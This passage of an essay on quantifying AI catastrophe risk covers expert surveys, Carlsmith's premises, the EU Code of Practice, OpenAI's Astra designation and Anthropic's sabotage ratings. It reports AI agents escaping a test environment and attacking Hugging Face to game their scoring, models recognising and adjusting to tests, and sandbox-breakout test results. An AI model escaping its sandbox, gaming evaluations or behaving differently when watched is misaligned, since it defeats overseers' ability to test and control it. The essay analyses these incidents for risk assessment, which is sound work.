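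Even on these smaller harms, the panels' estimates are hard to reconcile. If the 18 risks were independent and each had at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe within five years, the probability that at least one would do so would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The LEAP experts gave at most 25% to an AI-driven event by 2031 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Both panels can be right only if the risks tend to lead to catastrophes together, with at least seven doing so on average whenever any does.

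Individual researchers' estimates differ in their time frames and assumptions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. An official who averaged these with Hubinger's 10% within a decade would get a number that did not correspond to any one time frame or set of assumptions.

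The condition in Williams's estimate matters most for policy. People who give a low figure may be expecting governments to step in, so it would be a mistake to cite that figure as a reason for not stepping in. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that this problem is easier to handle for asteroids, where one can ask what would happen if nobody did anything. With AI, people would have to build the danger first, and companies work on controlling their systems anyway because customers want products that follow instructions. An assessor would therefore have to describe a specific policy, such as the rules in force on a certain date, and give the probability assuming it continues.

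Wording can distort an answer even when the definitions are careful. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about the automation of every occupation, the even-chance date was 2098. Portfolio notes that the researchers who ran the survey are not sure why the dates differ.

The Forecasting Research Institute made a reporting mistake of this kind in 2025. It asked its experts what share of the panel would later say the world looked most like the rapid scenario, then reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. It corrected this after a critic complained.

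### What 2026 added to the evidence

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, published by SMARTmania, summarises an investigation by two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them so that they could outwit it.

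None of the surveys above reflects this break-in, since even LEAP's ninth wave had closed a month earlier. The break-in is strong evidence about a narrow question. Large groups of AI agents have now broken into a real company without instructions, and before July people could only forecast whether that would happen.

Such an attack is much weaker evidence about extinction. By Bayes' theorem, its weight depends on how much more probable it is in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. If it is twice as probable, an assessor who started at 5% should move to about 10%. If it is equally probable in both, the 5% should not change. Somebody could also argue that early scares are more common in worlds that escape, because they make governments act in time. Some LEAP forecasters did expect warning events to bring protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If the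 attack is therefore half as probable in a world heading for catastrophe, the 5% should fall to under 3%. Nobody has data to choose between these ratios, because nobody has observed how either kind of world turns out.

There is better evidence about how capable the systems are becoming. METR measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. In May 2026 it reported that it could no longer measure the strongest models reliably, because they had reached the limit of its tests, about 16 hours. On 6 October OpenAI published a collection of mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. These results make the rapid scenario more probable, but they do not show whether people would lose control of such capable systems.

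### Carlsmith's six premises

One way to use such evidence is to split the question into parts, as the juice panel did. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Each probability below is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build, at a reasonable cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what they could do with power | 65% |
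| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

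Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

The premises don't need to be independent for this to work, because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

The format shows where two people disagree and which premise new evidence affects. METR's measurements mainly affect the first premise, and the attack on Hugging Face affects the third and fourth, although it cost far less than $1 trillion. But the final figure looks more precise than the judgements behind it. Replacing each probability with the band on EFSA's scale that contains it (and using 90 to 99% for the last) gives a product anywhere from 0.7% to 17%. Carlsmith's revision falls well within that range.

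Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that a single figure is misleading when the premises are this uncertain. For example, suppose two premises are each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, depending on facts nobody knows yet. Their product is equally likely to be 81%, 9%, 9% or 1%. The average is 25%, but in three cases out of four the true figure is 9% or less. Bates's best estimate for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI is 1.6%, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

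An official who has to decide today should still compare her threshold with 25%, the probability that both premises are true, rather than with the lower figure. The spread shows that further research could move the 25% a long way in either direction, which is why Aven wanted a rating of the evidence beside the probability. The calculation also assumes that the two uncertainties are unrelated. If the same unknown fact would raise or lower the probabilities of both premises together, their product is either 81% or 1%, and the average rises to 41%.

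A more serious limitation is that Carlsmith's premises describe one route to catastrophe. They leave out terrorists who use AI to make a disease, for example, and governments that use it to take permanent control. Like the 3% for the fruit coating, 5% is only the listed part of

P(catastrophe) = P(Carlsmith's route) + P(all the other routes),

if one avoids counting any future twice. The way one divides up the problem probably influences the result. People who write down a series of steps that must all happen will tend to end up with a small number, while the fault-tree experiments suggest that people who write down many separate routes will end up with a larger one.

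### Writing the scenarios first

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think the main problem is that the list of possible catastrophes is incomplete. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that "God alone knows". They propose deliberately moving events from the third group to the second and having people experienced in pricing disasters estimate each one.

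They take the idea from American terrorism insurance. In 2024 a federal programme required insurers to estimate what they would pay out if a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium exploded at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning. No such attack has ever happened, but the details gave insurers a specific event to base their estimates on.

For AI, an agency would write a scenario in similar detail, perhaps an attack on a city with a poison that an AI model helped to design. Insurance underwriters would then estimate the frequency and cost of such an event. The agency would add their estimate to its running total of the risk, publish the scenario and the figures, and write another scenario. Carpenter and colleagues want the scenario writers to be separate from the underwriters.

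In their mathematics, the expected yearly loss from a scenario is its frequency multiplied by its average cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the underwriters expect an event once in 200 years and a loss of $40 billion, which comes to $200 million a year. An analyst who studies only past disasters, and has a 25% chance of thinking of this event on her own, would leave out $150 million of that on average.

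The proposal answers the complaint that AI forecasters offer only vague worries, because underwriters can disagree about a particular scenario and give reasons. It may also calm exaggerated fears, since a catastrophe has to happen somehow and a scenario with a missing step is easier to doubt. But more rounds won't remove a bias that the underwriters share. Carpenter and colleagues' basic model assumes that pricing errors average out to zero, though they separately consider what happens if a frightened community overestimates a disaster.

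The method also cannot put a probability on events that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues leave these out of the estimate, and warn in a footnote that an analyst who has speculated a lot may become too confident about what remains. An agency could guard against this by tracking how quickly new scenarios start to repeat old ones. If the fiftieth round still produces a kind of disaster that no earlier round included, the list is far from complete.

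### Whether forecasters have a relevant record

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can earn trust on nearer questions, such as when AI will reach a particular level on a test. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it about 9%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which has an interest in its panel being accurate, said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress.

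If they have to choose, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the superforecasters' 0.38%, citing research in which trained forecasters did better than subject experts. But both groups were badly wrong about the Olympiad, and the superforecasters were further out, which is awkward for anyone who prefers their estimate.

It is tempting to conclude that the experts must be underestimating the danger as well. LEAP's figures show how far that goes. If rapid progress has a 25% chance and slow progress takes up the rest, the median expert's conditional answers combine to

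0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

by 2100. (This is rough, since medians don't combine exactly and LEAP also had a scenario in between.) Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50% brings the total to 6%, and even certainty brings it only to 10%. Correcting the experts' view of progress would therefore multiply their probability of catastrophe by at most 2.5, whereas the experts' median in 2022 was about eight times the superforecasters'.

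No track record supports the 2% and 10% estimates. A forecaster can predict every benchmark correctly and still have no idea whether a very capable system would stay under control, just as an expert who correctly predicts apple juice sales may know nothing about kidneys. Cooke's studies found that specialists are often overconfident even in their own field. The forecasting panels can at least collect forecasts on intermediate questions. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and anyone can check the outcome in a few years.

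### What a panel could report today

Under EFSA's rules, a panel would have to give its own range, starting with 0 to 100% and finding reasons for ruling out the ends. It could not adopt the 10% from a survey, or the range from 1 to 25%, which shows how much researchers disagree with one another.

For a smaller harm, a panel could probably defend "more likely than not (over 50%)". LEAP's median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. People already use AI in weapons, hospitals and computer networks, and 24 years is a long time. The public's median was lower, at 35%.

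A near date also helps. LEAP's experts estimated a 0.08% chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress is slow, and a 1% chance if it is rapid. A panel might agree on "less than 5%" and give reasons, such as how few ways there are to kill 800 million people and how much today's AI depends on people to keep it running. Members who share Williams's view could publish a minority opinion.

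For 2100, the panel no longer has reasons to support a useful range. It might rule out the very top of the scale, but a range of 0 to 90% would be useless, and EFSA calls such a result "inconclusive". The panel could still give a partial answer, as EFSA did for melamine, by estimating the harm from accidents and misuse *if people keep control of the systems*, and stating that it cannot quantify the probability that they will.

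EFSA would then want a list of what the figures leave out, with an explanation of each item:

- Nobody knows whether people can control systems more capable than themselves. None exists to test, and results from weaker ones may not carry over. This affects almost the whole estimate for 2100.
- AI systems may behave differently in use than in tests. Tests that resemble real use more closely might reduce this doubt.
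- Governments and companies might respond to a serious warning in time, or might not. The panel would state which policy it had assumed.
- There may be routes to catastrophe that nobody has described. New scenarios would shorten this part of the list without ever completing it.

The panel could not call any of these doubts probably minor, but it could not call them overwhelming either. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a Svenska Dagbladet poll of 50 Nordic researchers. Three mathematicians put the risk by 2050 at 60 to 80%, others thought it low, and a third group said far too little was known to estimate it. Unlike most surveys, EFSA's rules allow that last answer.

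### Which food-safety arguments carry over

The argument that numbers expose disagreements applies well to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her probability of doom was only 15%, which bewildered experts. They see this as a sign that numbers are no use for communicating. But if Khan had called the risk "fairly low", nobody would have noticed how much she and the experts disagreed. EFSA's advice to define the question and publish the conditions applies at least as strongly to AI, where definitions differ more.

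EFSA's claim that panels can usually give a number is harder to apply to AI. A food assessor who worries about the liver knows what liver damage looks like. Carpenter and colleagues make this comparison with new drugs, where the difficulty is finding out how probable the damage is at a given dose. An assessor who worries about AI often can't describe the damage, and has no equivalent of a dose below which it has not occurred. AI also has no equivalent of the margin of a million behind EFSA's 95 to 99% for BEH-TEBP, or of the 200 similar coatings from which a panel could estimate how often something unlisted goes wrong.

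AI testing also differs from animal testing because a rat's liver doesn't react to the purpose of the study. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. If systems can recognise a test and adjust to it, a hundred clean results may be little better evidence than one, because the same mistake would affect them all.

EFSA also argues that if somebody has to judge the probability, it should be the people who know the evidence. For a flame retardant those people are toxicologists, but for AI it is less clear who they are, because somebody who knows how to train a model may know little about how governments behave in a crisis. Many of the best-informed people also work for the companies they are judging. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of twelve current and former laboratory employees who gave interviews about the danger in 2026, told viewers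 to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her salary.

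## Writing AI safety rules when probabilities are disputed

AI companies mostly assess the dangers of their own models. In the EU, they can do this by following the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting, included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The safety chapter covers only the most advanced models and the large-scale dangers that the Act calls systemic risks.

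### What counts as an estimate

A company that signs the Code agrees to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but it can choose the form of the estimate. It may use a single word such as "moderate", a pair of words such as "unlikely" for the probability and "high" for the impact, a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros, or a full probability distribution.

EFSA would object to using a single word for both probability and severity, and would accept "unlikely" only with its probability range printed next to it. The Code's example gives no range, so one company could use "unlikely" to mean 20% and another to mean 0.1%. If both were assessing a possible €10 billion in damage, the expected loss would be €2 billion for the first and €10 million for the second.

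The estimate also matters less than one might expect, because companies decide whether a risk is acceptable mainly by looking at what the model can do. For each risk they define tiers of capability, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. Including estimates of risk in the definitions is optional. Using capability tiers avoids much of the dispute about probability, since people who disagree about the chance of a catastrophe can still agree that a model has passed a hacking test. But whoever set a tier must have thought that models below it were safe enough, so the tier still depends on a judgement about probability, made when it was set.

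The company has to leave a safety margin for uncertainty. The margin should allow for safeguards that people get round, for tests that fail to reveal everything a model can do, and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", or calibration. A company that has said "less than 5%" twenty times can at least compare that figure with how often the event happened, but it can't work out how accurate it was if it only said "moderate".

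EFSA leaves officials to decide how much risk to accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that under the Code companies decide this for themselves. But they must set their criteria in advance, so they can't relax them when a launch is due, and they must send the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies going ahead.

Two of the Code's requirements would have helped with BSE. The report must describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and the company must review its whole safety framework at least every twelve months once a model is on the market. Article 7 of the food law requires a review only of protective measures, but the Code requires one after a company decides to proceed.

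The Code's preamble mentions the precautionary principle for risks that can't yet be fully assessed from the available data. The only consequence is that companies should consider where current trends in research and adoption are heading when they list risks. This adds risks to the list but doesn't change who bears the burden of proof.

### "We cannot rule out"

OpenAI sets its own tiers in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical tier for hacking if it can, without a person guiding it, either find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

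In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, one of its upcoming models, had reached this tier, but it gave no probability. The statement is true whether the probability is 2% or 98%, so an official would have learned very little from it about how worried to be.

It was much more useful as a trigger. OpenAI tightened its security and extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent. It paused internal work on the model that didn't meet the stricter requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported. In effect, OpenAI treated Astra as Critical until somebody could show that it wasn't. Stirling wants people to argue about this shift in the burden of proof, and here a company applied it to itself. The response also met the test the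 judges set in Pfizer's case, because the suspicion came from evaluations of the model, not conjecture.

The rule worked well here partly because more testing could answer the question within weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed Astra did. The wording became stronger each time, and a reader can guess that the probability rose from well above zero to well above half, but OpenAI never gave a figure.

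A panel at EFSA would also have asked what "many" means. To support its conclusion, OpenAI described one test in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and another in which it took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. Astra also scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws. Because the model might have seen these flaws in training, OpenAI built a new benchmark from 20 more recent ones, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while working on it. These results are impressive, but someone still had to decide that a browser and an operating system, with whatever else the company tested, represent "many" critical systems. In August, OpenAI resolved this vagueness in favour of caution, so it did no harm. Another company close to a launch could use it to conclude that its model had not reached the tier.

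### "Very low"

In its report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means harmful actions that the model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment (the model acting against its developers' intentions) as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the rating for Claude Opus 5, released in July, was "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

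By Anthropic's own account, the risk has risen, but the label is still "very low." An official learns the direction of the change, which is useful, but not the starting level or whether the risk doubled or became a hundred times larger. A doubling may not change what she does if "very low" means 1 in 10,000, but it probably should if the label means 3%, since the outcome is a catastrophe.

Under EFSA's rules, Anthropic would have to state an upper limit for the risk, even a rough one such as "less than 1%", or drop the words "very low". It would have to drop "not negligible" either way, because the official makes that judgement.

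Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) does support the label with a series of claims about sabotage. The first is about what to expect before testing, given experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and the difficulty of producing a model that is coherently or subtly misaligned. Another is about the results of the company's alignment assessment. These claims resemble the juice panel's list of premises, so Anthropic could give a minimum probability for each. If the conclusion needs all of them, subtracting all the claims' maximum chances of being false from 1 would give a minimum probability for the conclusion. If any one of them would be enough, the minimum would be higher, so readers would want to know which case applies.

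Some of the ratings also depend on earlier ones. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 notes that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risk the company had rated as very low, and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying signs. EFSA's panels do something similar when they follow a standardised procedure and look only for what is new. This saves work, but if the first assessment was wrong, the later ones will probably be wrong too. The Code allows companies to compare a new model with a safe reference model if they justify the choice.

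*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the card's reassurance in places goes further than its evidence. The tests may not measure what they are meant to measure, the model may notice that it is being tested, and the AI models that judge its behaviour are very similar to it. The last problem is the same as with the mislabelled batch, because a judge that shares the model's blind spots adds little evidence. The post doesn't claim that any of this shows that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

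### One sentence rewritten

When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, it also announced that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". The word "sufficiently" combines a scientific judgement about how large the risk is with a decision about how much risk to accept. Here is roughly what EFSA's rules would require instead, with blanks where OpenAI has published nothing to fill them:

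> If OpenAI releases Astra with the safeguards it described on 1 September 2026, there is a less than [__]% probability that criminals using the model, or the model acting without permission, will cause severe harm within [__] months. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with hacking, it refused 91.5% of requests. In simulated tests, it never tried to break into the systems around it. The estimate assumes that Astra will behave in use as it did in these tests. It leaves out [__] because [__].

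Different people should fill in the blanks. Experts can supply the percentage, but the number of months depends on what the decision is for. The decision-maker should also write a second sentence giving the highest probability at which the release should go ahead. OpenAI is both assessor and decision-maker, so it could write both sentences, but publishing them separately would let others accept its estimate and reject its limit.

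The missing percentage can't be calculated from the two test results. The 91.5% figure, up from 59% for the previous model, is the share of requests refused in one set of tests, but a criminal can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, such as automatic filters and checks on suspicious accounts. The true chance could therefore be much lower, but the refusal rate doesn't show how much lower.

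The previous model, tested without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of the simulated tests, so a rate of zero is a large improvement. How reassuring it is depends on the number of tests. After 100 tests without an attempt, a true rate of 3% is still just about plausible, since a model with that rate would make no attempts about one time in twenty. After 1,000 tests, the same is true of a rate of 0.3%.

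In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) would add a line to the statement. Like Aven, they want evaluators to rate the knowledge behind a probability, and they use the ratings strong, moderate and weak. They reviewed studies of bias in AI hiring tools and found that three-quarters of the results had no estimate of how much they might vary. Bias in hiring is easier to measure than the risk of catastrophe, because researchers can run the same tool on thousands of CVs, so a lack of data can't be the only reason evaluators leave out uncertainty.

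### Setting a numerical limit

The Code lets companies build risk estimates into their tiers, so a regulator could go further and set a numerical limit. Britain already has something like this for emergencies in general. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those that officials judge less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year.

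Even the sceptical forecasts of AI catastrophe are above that floor. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year if spread evenly. But the assessment could still exclude the risk if most of the danger is more than two years away. To apply a floor that low, officials would also have to tell 1 in 20,000 from 1 in 200,000, and the studies of expert judgement have tested almost no probabilities below about 1 in 20.

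A regulator can avoid asking for such a figure directly by calculating the expected harm from its parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 criminal groups a year try to break into hospital networks, that 2% succeed, and that each success does €50 million of damage. A new AI model triples the success rate of any group that gets past its safeguards, and 10% of the groups do. The extra damage in a year is

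200 × 10% × (6% − 2%) × €50 million = €40 million.

Police and insurers could supply the number of attacks, the usual success rate and the damage. Experts would have to judge the other two inputs, how much the model helps and what share of groups get past the safeguards. Suppose they estimate that the model multiplies the success rate by 1.5 to 10 and that 2% to 30% of groups get through. The extra damage then ranges from €2 million to €540 million. A limit of €100 million falls inside that range, so the calculation doesn't settle whether the company may release the model.

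The estimate can still help researchers choose what to study next. They could have one group attack a practice network with the model's help and another without it, a test method listed in the Code. They could also pay outsiders to attack the model's safeguards. Each study would narrow one of the two ranges. The total would still leave out people who would never have tried without the model, and attacks on anything other than hospitals.

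These numbers are small enough that past cases can inform most of the inputs. For an attack that has never happened, experts would have to estimate every input, and the answer would be no more reliable than their judgement.

### A duty to act without a figure

Druzin and colleagues argue from international law that states have a duty to regulate AI even though scientists disagree on the probability that it will cause human extinction. They write that people generally agree the probability is not zero, and argue that because extinction would be irreversible, states may not use the lack of certainty as a reason to wait. They derive the duty from the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which they treat as a general principle of international law, although they acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact contours.

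A probability above zero is a very weak condition, since there is also some chance that restricting AI will cause deaths, perhaps by delaying a vaccine. Druzin and colleagues rely on a stronger condition, a "non-trivial" chance, and cite a survey in which over a third of researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century. That figure is a share of researchers, though it is easy to mistake for a probability. A court applying the test from Pfizer's case would ask what scientific findings support the worry. A government would probably do better to cite Astra's results, or the attack on Hugging Face, than a survey of opinions.

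The duty also doesn't determine which measures a state should take. Making companies report their largest training runs costs little, and someone who puts the risk at 0.1% might well agree to it. A worldwide ban on such runs would cost a great deal, and governments debating one would soon be arguing about probabilities again. The legal argument is most useful against a government that cites uncertainty as its reason for doing nothing.

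### Preparing for crises without ranking them

Governments also have to prepare for accidents and attacks that rules fail to prevent. They usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top of the list. Mengesha and colleagues think this is a mistake for AI. An influenza pandemic headed Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues suggest asking instead what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises.

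One analysis of government capabilities covers four kinds of danger: AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and AI that helps a few people seize power. The scenarios for each kind vary along three yes-or-no dimensions, such as whether anyone intended the harm, which makes eight combinations. The analysis assesses whether each capability would apply in each scenario, whether officials could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it. It also scores how effective the capability would be and how much harm it would do to others.

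A government can apply different rules to the resulting table. A cautious government might want capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire, while another might care only about the worst cases. In the pilot, most of these rules ranked the same capabilities near the top, in particular mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries. If a larger study confirmed this, officials could start building those capabilities without first agreeing on how probable each crisis is. But when Mengesha and colleagues counted only capabilities that would decisively stop a crisis, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, and the ability to contain AI systems already in use came first with 32%.

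The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, none of them more than twice, and presents the rankings as illustrations. More ratings would not fix a further problem with the scoring. A capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it helps, so every scenario counts equally. That works much like giving them all the same probability, and it has the weakness that Keynes found in the principle of indifference, since splitting one cyberattack scenario into two would raise the score of everything useful against cyberattacks. Mengesha and colleagues recognise that the choice of scenarios can distort the result, and mention that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios in the United States were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Their remedy is to fix the dimensions in advance and publish them, which opens the choice to criticism but still leaves it to judgement.

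The method makes most sense for capabilities that are cheap or useful in many crises. If a government can afford only one of two expensive capabilities, and each helps in a different kind of crisis, it seems to need some idea of which crisis is more probable before it can choose.

### When the precaution needs a probability of its own

Some precautionary rules still depend on the disputed probability, but at a different step. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, gives an example from the debate about whether AI systems could suffer. If they can, people may be causing suffering on an industrial scale, but if they can't, protecting them wastes money that could have helped people or animals.

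The precautionary approach is to take inexpensive measures to protect any AI that has a high enough probability of being sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad. The philosopher Jonathan Birch suggests that the threshold should be a chance that it would be "irresponsible to ignore", without giving a figure. But McClelland's main difficulty is with the probability itself, because experts disagree about which signs of consciousness count, whether those signs mean anything in a machine, and whether a machine could be conscious at all. If one careful assessor says 0.1% and another says 30%, almost any sensible threshold lies between them, so the rule doesn't settle whether to protect the AI.

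Others would avoid the problem with a moratorium on building any AI whose consciousness is uncertain, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed. This rule requires no probability estimate, but regulators would still have to decide which systems are certainly not conscious and which might be. Some experts are confident that today's language models are not conscious, so under this rule they would let companies keep building them, while experts who consider the question open would forbid it.

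McClelland suggests asking instead whether an AI has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. He compares this with asking whether sharks experience colour. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so we can answer no without deciding whether they are conscious. Some people object that an unconscious feeling is a contradiction in terms. He replies that researchers only need to identify states that would be feelings if the system were conscious.

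In EFSA's terms, this replaces a question that the panel can't quantify with a conditional one that it might be able to. The gain is easy to see in symbols. Since an AI has to be conscious and also have such states in order to suffer,

P(sentient) ≤ P(it has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious).

If researchers put the conditional probability at 1%, the probability that the AI is sentient is at most 1%, whatever anyone believes about machine consciousness. If they put it at 80%, the probability that the AI is sentient could be anything from 0 to 80%, so the dispute about machine consciousness still matters. Researchers can therefore use the conditional question to show that protection is unnecessary, but not that it is needed.

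McClelland thinks a revised version of the rule against building such systems is more promising. If developers avoided creating AI with states of this kind, nobody would need to estimate the probability that it was conscious. Developers would still have to decide how sure they must be that the states were absent. He expects ordinary research to reduce that uncertainty, but not uncertainty about consciousness.
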